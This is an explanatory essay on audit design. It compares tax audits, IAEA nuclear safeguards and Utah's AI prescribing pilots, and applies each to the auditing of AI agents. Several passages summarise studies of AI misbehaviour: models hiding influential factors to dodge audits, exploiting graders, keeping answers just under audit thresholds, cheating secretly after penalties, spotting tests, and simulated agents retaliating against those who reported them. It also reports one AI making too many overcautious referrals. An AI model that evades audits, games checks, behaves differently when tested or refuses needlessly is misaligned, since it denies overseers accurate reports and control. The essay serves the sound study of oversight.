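Suppose a teacher earns $57,000 from her school, which reports it, and $3,000 from private lessons, which nobody else reports. If she hides half of her income from lessons, she conceals only 2.5% of her total income. If every taxpayer were like her, the country's overall evasion rate would be low, even though each person hid half of the income they could hide.

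An organisation can divide an AI agent's work in the same way. The payment provider has its own record of every refund the kettle shop's agent issues, so software can easily check the amounts. But no outside record shows whether the agent was right to grant a refund, so the shop's auditors should spend more of their time on those decisions.

### Announcing audits to Indonesian villages

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the threat of a guaranteed audit on village road projects in Indonesia. The experiment covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run experiments on poverty. The usual chance of a government audit was 4%, but some villages learned that their project was certain to be audited.

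Engineers then independently estimated the material and labour each road had used and what it should have cost. The difference between their estimate and the village's official accounts was the missing spending. Announcing the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points.

On a $10,000 road, that would save $800. On 100 such roads, the government would save $80,000 and carry out 96 more audits, so the policy would pay for itself if each audit cost less than about $830. An earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that the actual savings were more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

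Encouraging villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials. Perhaps villagers could easily tell when they hadn't been paid, but not how much gravel should have gone into the road.

The result shows what happens when an audit becomes certain, so a government can't use it to estimate the gain from raising the audit rate from 4% to 10%. A 100% rate also means paying to audit every project, and much of the appeal of deterrence is that auditing only a few projects might be enough.

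### What audits bring in

IRS auditors recommended $26.8 billion of additional tax in 2025, or about $54,000 per audit. Taxpayers can dispute these amounts, and the IRS collects some of the money much later or never. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reports that audits brought in $6.5 billion in 2025, down from $10.0 billion the year before, and attributes the fall largely to staff cuts. The IRS also started about 43,000 audits of people who reported more than $400,000 of income, 27% fewer than the year before, according to the tax website Taxgirl (2026).

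None of these figures includes deterrence, which accounted for most of the savings from Medicare's hospital audits. Suppose an audit recovers $1,000 from a shopkeeper, who then pays $400 more tax in each of the next three years. The later payments total $1,200, more than the audit recovered, but they won't appear in its results. If other shopkeepers hear about the audit and pay more too, the authority will collect even more without knowing that the audit was the reason.

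*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academics use language models, describes a study by Choi and Kim, who used GPT-4 to estimate which companies had faced a tax audit. They found that audits significantly reduced tax avoidance, even after the audits ended, but that audited companies also invested less. Authorities rarely select companies for audit at random, so the Danish experiment is better evidence that the audits themselves changed behaviour.

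### Random and targeted audits

The IRS selects some tax returns for audit at random and others by computer screening. The random sample shows how common evasion is, and screening helps auditors find more of it.

Suppose a town has 10,000 taxpayers. Of the 1,000 who run cash businesses, 30% evade tax, and of the other 9,000, 2% do. The tax authority can afford 500 audits.

| How the authority uses 500 audits | Evaders it can expect to find | What it learns about evasion in the town |
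|---|---|---|
| All at random | 24 | About 4.8% of taxpayers evade |
| All on cash businesses | 150 | Nothing about the other 9,000 taxpayers |
| 400 on cash businesses, 100 at random | 125 | A rough estimate of the overall rate |

If the authority audits only cash businesses, it will never catch the 180 evaders among the other taxpayers. More of those taxpayers may start to evade once they realise they won't be audited. If the authority moves 100 audits to a random sample, it will miss about 25 of the evaders it would have found, but everyone will have some chance of being audited, and the random audits can reveal new kinds of evasion.

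Targeting is especially weak when the audited party controls the information that auditors use to choose what to audit. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial language models on this problem. A model answered a question and then reported how much each part of the question had influenced its answer. For example, when asked which of two candidates a manager would hire, a model might report that punctuality mattered a lot and race didn't matter at all. The researchers could check this by changing a candidate's race and seeing whether the answer changed. Each check took several trials, so their method assumed a limited budget.

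If auditors check mainly the parts that the model reports as important, the model can avoid checks by reporting that nothing was important. Even an honest report can lose points in a check, because a few trials may not match the true rate. If changing a detail alters the answer half the time, the correct report is 50%, but an auditor who runs three trials can observe only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

When the researchers spelled out the payoffs, the models almost always hid the important factors under this rule and almost always reported them truthfully when the choice of audits didn't depend on the report. The difference between the rules had much less effect when the models had to infer the payoffs. Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving at least a small share of audits for checks that the report can't influence. An AI agent that labels some of its actions "routine" could likewise escape scrutiny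 if auditors looked only at the rest.

### When the threat of an audit works

Deterrence depends on people knowing that the risk has changed. The Indonesian government told villages about the audits, and the Danish taxpayers received letters. A company that secretly doubles its audit rate will catch more bad plans, but the increase won't deter anyone until people notice it.

The penalty must also outweigh the gain, after allowing for audits that miss the problem. In the inspection game, auditors who catch 80% of the evasion they examine must audit 62.5% of taxpayers instead of 50% to deter evasion. If they catch only 40%, even auditing everyone won't deter it unless the fine goes up.

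A very large fine can't always make up for rare audits, because someone with $20,000 in assets can't pay a fine of $326,000. This is called the judgment-proof problem.

### Who is deterred when an AI system wrote the plan

If an AI agent prepares the kettle shop's tax return, the shop pays any fine. Its owner can respond by supervising the agent more closely, repairing it or replacing it. Audits can therefore deter the shop even if the agent has no information about them.

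But the threat of an audit may be too weak to make the owner correct honest mistakes. Suppose the agent makes an error that cuts the shop's tax bill by $1,000, and the fine is another $1,000. The error saves the shop $1,000 if nobody finds it and costs an extra $1,000 if an auditor does. An owner who cares only about money will therefore pay to prevent such errors only if the chance of an audit is above 50%, the same threshold as for deliberate evasion. She will still be willing to fix errors that make her pay too much tax.

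An AI agent may respond to penalties differently from the owner. It has no savings to lose, and it may not remember a penalty from one session to the next. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested whether sanctions work on agents directly. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, they put agents running on Grok models in a simulated town where the agents could work, vote and talk, but also steal, attack each other and set fire to buildings.

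In one version, software blocked all 341 attempted crimes across 18 runs before they could take effect. In another, agents could commit crimes but faced sanctions if someone reported and proved them. When agents could file reports from anywhere, the town's signed record of every action proved 92% of reports, while witnesses alone proved 42%. The runs that used the record had fewer crimes in four of five comparisons.

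The sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of simulated time. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed at least 86% of the crimes in every run. Offenders also later targeted the agents that had reported them.

This study directly compares checks before and after an action, and the earlier check did much better. But the results come from one family of models, and the researchers' instructions prompted the main offender to behave badly. The researchers also designed the technology they tested. The agents faced sanctions for crimes that others reported, which isn't the same as knowing that auditors will examine, say, one action in ten.

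### Penalties during training

Developers can also apply audits and penalties while they train a model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an "incentive" here means only that training increases the probability of a behaviour. A penalty can therefore change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't fear it or know about it.

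Researchers trained two models together, one to solve programming problems and the other to audit its answers. The mathematics is the same as in the inspection game. As penalties make the first model more reliable, the second gains less from auditing and does less of it, so bad answers return. The researchers therefore kept adjusting both models' rewards during training. This reduced confident but wrong answers on programming tests by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives.

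In the basic inspection game, only the average penalty matters, so a 2% chance of a $50 fine deters as well as a 20% chance of a $5 fine. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on small models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. An automatic grader scored each model, and the model could learn to exploit the grader, for example by adding needless formatting or invented details. In randomly chosen cases, an audit replaced that score with a better grader's and deducted a fine if the first score was much too high.

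The researchers held constant the product of the audit rate and the fine. Other AI models then compared the trained model's answers with its answers from before this training.

| Audit rate | Size of fine | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. The researchers think this is partly because a few huge fines can dominate the updates to the model and make training erratic. When they audited 5% of answers and corrected the score without a fine, the model won 68.0% of comparisons, so the fine seems to have had an effect beyond that of the correction.

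Wang and colleagues also tried auditing answers on which two graders disagreed strongly. The model then won 73.1% of comparisons, but they audited 8.2% of answers instead of the intended 5%, and the gain per audit was about the same as with random audits. There was weak evidence that the model had learned to keep some answers just below the threshold for an audit, as taxpayers sometimes do with their incomes.

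Penalties can also teach an AI model to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which an agent can solve some tasks but not others. After the developer introduces a penalty for cheating, the agent learns to work honestly on the tasks it can solve and to cheat secretly on those it can't. If the developer also rewards the agent enough for reporting that a task is impossible, it learns to report the tasks it can't solve instead of cheating on them. A company that penalises an AI agent for every unfinished task may therefore get more false claims of success.

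Developers may also be able to influence a model by keeping it unsure whether a task is real. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* argues that this uncertainty could make a badly behaved AI system reveal itself in some tests and behave well in some real tasks. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 tasks are secretly tests. If the agent can't tell which, it loses on average by cheating when the penalty in a test is more than nine times the gain in a real task. If it can recognise 90 of the tests, only ten remain among the 910 tasks that seem real, and the penalty would have to be more than 90 times the gain.

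## Nuclear safeguards: inspection in time to prevent a weapon

A tax authority can catch an evader years later and still collect the money, but nuclear inspectors need to discover that a country has secretly taken plutonium from a civilian plant before it builds a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has therefore based its inspection schedules on how quickly nuclear material could become a weapon.

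### What the inspectors check

Nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to let the IAEA verify that their nuclear material is used only for peaceful purposes. These checks are called *safeguards*. The IAEA applied them in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. *Diversion* means taking material for a weapon or for an unknown purpose.

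The IAEA doesn't approve each use of nuclear material, so a plant can load fuel into a reactor without asking the agency's permission. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports changes. Inspectors later compare the reports with the plant's records, count the items and measure some of them. A state must also send the IAEA the design of a new plant before any material arrives there, but this is to help inspectors plan their checks, not to request permission.

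The IAEA's founding statute allows the agency to approve the method a state uses to extract plutonium from spent fuel, and to require the state to hand over any plutonium it doesn't need for peaceful purposes. In *IAEA Inspections and Safeguards*, Sokolski (2025) suggests that the agency consider using these powers. Handing over the surplus would reduce the maximum harm by leaving the state with less plutonium to divert.

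### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is currently 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

The IAEA also estimates the *conversion time*, or how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. It assumes the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process and prepared the rest of the weapon. The *timeliness goals* are targets for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, and they determine how often inspectors visit.

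| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Unused fuel containing plutonium | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the same goals that Sokolski listed as official 20 years later. Cochran thinks the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal is reasonable. He estimates that Los Alamos took nine days or less in 1945 to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb.

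The IAEA now plans its inspections for each state as a whole, and it may accept slower detection where it has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It reached that conclusion for 75 states in 2024. Roberts explains in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency can't afford to meet the timeliness goals at every facility, and that many facilities pose very little risk. Even in 2000, the agency fully met the goals for the most sensitive materials at only 85% of facilities, according to FDD (2017), an American think tank.

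### Detection delay and time to harm

An audit can prevent irreversible harm only if detection and response together take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible. The monthly goal for metal doesn't meet this condition. If inspectors visit on the first of every month, a state can take plutonium metal on the second and have finished parts by about the 12th, almost three weeks before the inspectors return.

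Detection on the 3rd might not be soon enough either. Cochran points out that before diplomatic pressure could begin, IAEA staff would have to report to the agency's Board of Governors, which would then have to report to the UN Security Council. He concludes that one month is both longer than the conversion time and too short for diplomacy to work.

Sokolski says that timely detection is impossible for metal and for fresh fuel containing plutonium. He wants the IAEA to distinguish material it can safeguard from material it can only monitor, with military-style security for the second kind. Guards may prevent theft, but they are unlikely to prevent the government that employs them from taking the material.

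The same rule can set the audit interval for an AI agent. Suppose the kettle shop's agent can change a supplier's bank details, the shop pays its suppliers five days after any change, and staff need a day to correct a mistake. An auditor has to check every change within four days. If the agent can also pay the supplier instantly, an audit afterwards will be too late to stop the payment.

An organisation can also slow the harm instead of speeding up the audit. Inspectors have months to notice a diversion if a country keeps only low-enriched uranium, but days if it keeps plutonium metal. The cloud provider Railway similarly delayed deletions by 48 hours.

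### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely need to measure everything in a store. Unlike a factory inspector, who wants to know what share of the items are defective, they want a good chance of finding at least one item that someone has emptied or replaced with a dummy. The IAEA calculates the sample size as:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here *N* is the number of items in the store, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and *d* is the number of items a state would have to take to get a significant quantity. If inspectors check *n* of the *N* items, each missing item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all *d* are left out is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for *n* gives the formula.

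Suppose a store holds 200 containers, each with 1 kg of plutonium. A state needs eight of them for a significant quantity, and the inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing the diversion:

n = 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8)) = 50.02

The IAEA rounds up, so the inspectors check 51 containers. Krieger and Burr describe the formula as an approximation in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, and in this case an exact calculation gives 50. Checking a quarter of the containers is enough because the state has to escape notice eight times, and its chance of doing so is only about 10% (0.75 to the power of eight).

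| Plutonium in each item | Items a state must take | Items to check out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 180 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 137 |
| 2 kg | 4 | 88 |
| 1 kg | 8 | 51 |
| 100 g | 80 | 6 |

If a single item contains enough plutonium for a bomb, inspectors have to check 90% of the items to have a 90% chance of finding the missing one. A small sample is therefore enough only when serious harm takes many separate acts. Sampling works well against an AI agent that would have to make hundreds of small wrong payments to ruin a company, but it does little to protect against one that could delete the company's only database with one command.

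The number of containers inspectors must check also depends heavily on how much material is considered dangerous. Cochran cites an earlier report he co-wrote, which proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. A single 1 kg container would then hold a significant quantity, and the inspectors would have to check 180 containers instead of 51.

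The IAEA also uses smaller samples. In the store of 1 kg containers, inspectors would check 17 for a 50% chance of detection, or six for a 20% chance. If they checked a new random six every month, they would have a 93% chance of finding a diversion within a year, but only a 20% chance on the first visit. That could be adequate for material that takes a year to convert, but it would be inadequate if a state could convert the material in ten days.

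### Thefts too small to notice

A state can also take a little from every item. Removing 40 g from each of the 200 containers yields 8 kg. Every container the inspectors pick will then be short, but only by 4% of its plutonium. Portable radiation-measuring instruments could miss the loss because they are accurate only to within 1% to 10%, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Laboratory analysis is accurate to within 0.1% to 1%, but inspectors have to take samples of the material. They therefore check many items roughly and a few precisely.

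Plants that handle plutonium as liquid or powder are harder to check, because inspectors can't count separate items. Cochran estimates that the accounts of a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel are typically off by 0.5% to 1%. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year extracts about 800 kg of plutonium, so the discrepancy is 4 to 8 kg. A state could divert up to a significant quantity from such a plant each year and blame measurement error, and some commercial plants are ten times as large.

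Inspectors can detect more diversions if they accept more false alarms. Suppose a plant's annual accounts have a random error with a standard deviation of 4 kg, and a state takes 8 kg. If the IAEA sets its threshold so that an honest plant has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, the agency has a 37% chance of detecting the diversion. Accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm raises that to 64%, and accepting 10% raises it to 76%. Sokolski wants the agency to tolerate more than 5%, which makes sense when a missed diversion could lead to a nuclear weapon and a false alarm leads to an awkward investigation.

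Inspectors can't find material that a state never declared by sampling more of what it did declare. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to produce 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year would need about 500 square metres, a little more than a basketball court, and would be difficult to detect from outside. The IAEA began to look beyond declared sites in the early 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear work in Iraq and other states. A state with an *additional protocol* in force gives inspectors more information and access to more places, and 137 states had one in force in 2024.

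### Visits that plants can't predict

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a site with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. This gives a plant operator who has diverted some material time to borrow replacements from another plant until the inspectors leave. Inspectors can respond by visiting both plants at the same time.

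Inspectors can also arrive at short notice on a random date. At some fuel factories, the operator sends its production and shipping figures to an electronic mailbox almost as events happen, and the inspectors compare these figures with what they see. The operator therefore commits to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them. A company could likewise record an AI agent's actions in a log that the agent can't edit, and only then choose which ones to audit.

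The inspection game grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) gives an example with one guaranteed inspection at the end of the year and one surprise inspection on any of three earlier dates. If those dates are the ends of March, June and September, and the surprise visit always takes place in June, a state that diverts material in January or just after the June visit has six months before the next inspection.

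To minimise the average delay, the inspectors should choose March with probability one-third, June with probability one-half and September with probability one-sixth. The state can then expect five and a half months before detection, only about two weeks less than with the best fixed date.

Choosing the inspection date at random helps much more when inspectors have a deadline. If they must find the diversion within three months, a fixed June visit will fail because the state will time the diversion to avoid it. If they choose among the three dates with equal probability, they have a one in three chance of finding it in time, whenever the state acts. A state that weighs its gains against its losses will then comply only if it would lose more than twice as much by being caught in time as it would gain by succeeding.

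*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) shows how an inspector with few inspections can use them strategically and take the lead by announcing a strategy and committing to it. The inspector in this example could announce the probabilities without revealing the date. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) models someone who needs a series of thefts to get enough material for a bomb and gains most from completing the series. An inspector who discovers an early theft can still prevent the worst outcome.

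### Seals and cameras between visits

Inspectors seal containers and install cameras so that they can account for material while they are away. This is called *continuity of knowledge*. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but doesn't prevent them from doing so. If the seal is intact, inspectors can usually rely on their earlier measurement. If it is broken, they have to measure the contents again.

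A camera that only records is less useful than one that raises an alarm. Sokolski describes a 2005 internal IAEA audit that found 12 occasions in six years when cameras had stopped working for more than 30 hours. The agency learned of these failures only when inspectors collected the recordings, which happened every 90 days. A state could have taken plutonium metal while a camera was down and made it into bomb parts several weeks before anyone noticed the failure.

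Some cameras and sensors can now send data to the IAEA remotely, if the state allows it. A complete log of an AI agent's actions, like footage from an unwatched camera, will help an auditor work out what happened, but it won't shorten the detection delay unless a person or program reads it in time.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, so the visit never took place, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November 2026, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

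Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in that campaign. More nuclear facilities were attacked in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the latest quarter. Iran cites security concerns and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

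The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, dated 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kg, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60% enrichment, the level Iran had reached before the strikes, this contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By 19 November 2026, inspectors had been unable to check the stock for 524 days, while the longest conversion time for unused highly enriched uranium is three weeks.

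This doesn't show that Iran has made a weapon. The conversion times assume a state has working facilities and has prepared the other parts of a bomb, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. But the IAEA can no longer verify where the uranium is.

Restoring access won't fully restore that knowledge. If inspectors return and find 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain 24.5 kg of uranium-235 at 60% enrichment, almost a significant quantity. It might be under rubble, or someone might have moved it to a secret site. Seals and cameras could have helped settle the question if they had kept working, but new ones can't record what has already happened.

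The IAEA knew immediately that it had lost access, so faster detection would not have helped. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly urged Iran to let inspectors return. The agency can report a refusal and ask governments to act, but it can't force its way into a site.

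Such reports can still help governments decide whether to negotiate, impose sanctions or use force. They may also deter a state that expects other countries to respond. Roberts finds "scant evidence" that the IAEA has prevented a diversion in time. But if a government decided against building a bomb because it feared discovery, inspectors would have no diversion to find. The IAEA accepts that deterrence is essentially impossible to measure.

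An organisation that audits AI agents can let its auditors stop the activity they inspect, a power that the IAEA lacks. An auditor who finds on Monday that an agent is copying confidential files can then suspend it that day. If she had to wait for a committee that meets on Thursday to withdraw its access, the agent would have three more days to copy files.

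## AI prescribing in Utah: approval, full review, then a weekly sample

Utah's regulators, unlike the IAEA, can stop the activity they oversee, and they are using this power to move an AI system from approval to audit in stages. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues first-time acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Physicians review the AI's work in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

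### The three stages

*Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) describes an app that asks adults in Utah to verify their identity, consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

| Stage | Patients | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians separately approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
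| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews every case afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

Accounts of the later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in stage 2 and a weekly sample in stage 3. Lund, reporting the company's announcement, describes reviews at least weekly and then a review of 10% of prescriptions each month. It is also unclear whether the 500 include the first 100, though KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* refers to the next 500 or so.

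To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so sampling can't begin before 28 December 2026.

### Limits on the harm

The pilot covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne in adults. The AI can choose only from a list of approved treatments, and patients with severe acne go to a human doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla's exemption from state rules to the plan it submitted.

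A patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it, and the app's weekly check-ins will reveal some mistakes without an audit. But neither limits the harm from a condition the AI overlooks. If the app misses something more serious than acne, even a harmless cream could delay the patient's diagnosis.

### What the first 600 patients can show

By the rule of three, if there are no errors among 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If there are none among 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%. Even if one prescription in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no serious harm among 500 patients.

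The absence of adverse events in the first stage is even weaker evidence that the AI itself is safe, because physicians may have stopped harmful prescriptions it proposed. It shows that the AI and two physicians are safe together. The number of prescriptions the physicians rejected measures the AI's own performance.

If each patient has one prescription and physicians must agree with at least 95 of the first 100, the AI can meet the agreement target even if physicians disagree with up to five.

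| True rate of agreement | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|
| 97% | 92% |
| 96% | 79% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 92% | 18% |
| 90% | 6% |

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. An AI with an agreement rate of exactly 96% would miss the first-stage target about one time in five, and one with a rate of 92% would have nearly a one-in-five chance of meeting it. The second stage is a much better test because it covers 500 prescriptions, which gives an AI at 92% less than a 1% chance of reaching 95%.

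### The earlier pilot: renewing prescriptions

Another company, Doctronic, has been testing an AI in Utah that renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. It can't start a treatment, change one or renew controlled substances. Its review stages are longer, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. Physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients, review every decision after it is made for the next 1,000, and then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second stage as a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check.

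The worst mistakes could do more harm than with acne creams, because Doctronic's list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Too much of a blood thinner can cause dangerous bleeding, and a patient who runs out may have a stroke, so a wrong refusal can be as harmful as a wrong renewal. There will also be little evidence about each drug. If the 1,250 patients were spread evenly, there would be fewer than seven per drug.

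Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months, when every renewal still needed a physician's approval. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported the AI in 97% of cases. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious.

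This means about 22 renewals that neither physician supported and 87 unnecessary referrals for every 1,000 requests. The AI therefore made about four times as many overcautious mistakes as unsupported renewals. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

Whether an AI meets a target can also depend on how agreement is defined. On these figures, Doctronic's AI would fail Nolla's 95% target if only the first physician's opinion counted, but pass if agreement from either physician were enough. The same could happen with Nolla's two physicians. If each independently approves 97% of prescriptions, both will approve 94% and at least one will approve 99.9%.

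About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself analysed the cases where the AI and physicians disagreed and rated the risk as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses that an audit of ordinary patients would probably miss. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

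### How large the sample needs to be

In the third stage, a physician needs to notice if the AI gets worse. Suppose physicians normally disagree with 4% of Nolla's prescriptions. The table shows how many prescriptions must be sampled each week to have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate in the first week, with false alarms in no more than 5% of normal weeks.

| Disagreement rises from 4% to | Weekly sample | Disagreements that raise an alarm |
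|---|---|---|
| 8% | About 210 | 14 or more |
| 12% | 65 | 6 or more |
| 20% | 21 | 3 or more |

Nolla would have to issue 650 prescriptions a week to get 65 cases a week from a 10% sample. If it issued 600 a month, the sample would take more than a month to reach 65. A fixed percentage therefore gives the weakest protection when the service is small, which is when physicians could most easily review more cases. Nolla could instead set a minimum number of cases to review each week and let the percentage fall as the service grows.

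A sample of 60 a month is even less likely to reveal a rare but serious mistake. If the AI made such a mistake in 1% of cases, a month's sample would have a 45% chance of including at least one.

### The same mistake in many patients

Auditing one AI model is in some ways easier than auditing many doctors. An auditor who reads one chart from each of 100 doctors learns about their average but almost nothing about any one of them, whereas 100 charts from a single AI model are all evidence about the same prescriber.

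But the AI can make the same mistake with every similar patient. Suppose 2% of an app's users have rosacea, a skin condition that can look like acne, and the AI always prescribes acne cream for it. Among 10,000 patients, it will make this mistake 200 times. If 100 doctors treated those patients instead, and five of them made the same mistake, about ten patients would get the wrong cream.

With a 10% sample, an average of nine rosacea patients will get the wrong cream before the auditor picks the file of one who did. More will get it before she reads that file, especially if she reviews the sample only once a month. Once she recognises the mistake, the company can correct the AI for everyone and search its records for earlier patients. With the doctors, she would have to find and correct all five.

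Shared mistakes also make the overall error rate less reassuring. Among the first 500 patients, about ten would have rosacea. Even if the AI treated all 500 correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 26% for rosacea patients, compared with 0.6% for patients overall.

*ReplayRCA* offers some evidence from 2026 that running a model again may not correct its mistakes. Agents rarely recovered from the study's 62 failures, even when restarted. Canale and Soulis chose the failures for that reason, so the study doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

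Another model may not correct it either. For five of the 62 failures, none of the 13 models that attempted a repair succeeded. Those five may just have been hard, but an AI auditor would have failed to correct the same cases as the other models. Doctronic's plan for Utah includes a language model that reviews every patient's conversation. It can read far more than a physician can, but the physicians' sample is still needed to find mistakes that both models make.

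### When the model changes

After the physicians found many referrals too cautious, one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could remove dozens of unnecessary referrals at once. It would also make the earlier results a poorer guide to the AI's performance, because the AI would be approving requests it used to send to a physician.

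In the example of 1,000 requests, physicians agreed with about 193 of the 280 referrals. If the new version approves all 87 requests that the old one referred unnecessarily, but also 10% of the other 193, unsupported renewals would rise from about 22 to 41. That is about twice as many as an auditor relying on the earlier figures would expect.

Frequent updates can also prevent evidence from building up. If a company audits 60 prescriptions a month and changes its model every month, it never has more than 60 audits of the version in use. Even if all 60 are clean, the error rate could be as high as 5%. Earlier audits keep some of their value when an update changes very little, but the company has to show this for each update.

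One way to check an update is to run old cases through the new version. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If an update changed the AI's answer in 100 of them, physicians could read those 100 instead of starting again. Old cases can't show how the new version will handle kinds of patients they don't include, so the company should also return to reviewing every prescription for a while after a large update.

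### Supporters and critics

Supporters emphasise access to care. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, points to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. Fadul argues that dermatologists who see fewer simple acne cases will have more time for melanoma. He hopes to extend the service to patients aged 13 and over, and sees promise in using AI to treat urinary tract infections and influenza. Each extension would bring new kinds of mistakes, so the results for adults with acne would not justify reviewing only a weekly sample from the start.

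The strongest opposition has been to the Doctronic pilot. In April 2026, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board called for its suspension and said the state hadn't consulted them before authorising it, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and that later stages would begin only if the AI proved safe. This is a good answer for the first stage, but the board was worried about the later ones, when physicians would stop approving renewals. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, and Boyd says board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

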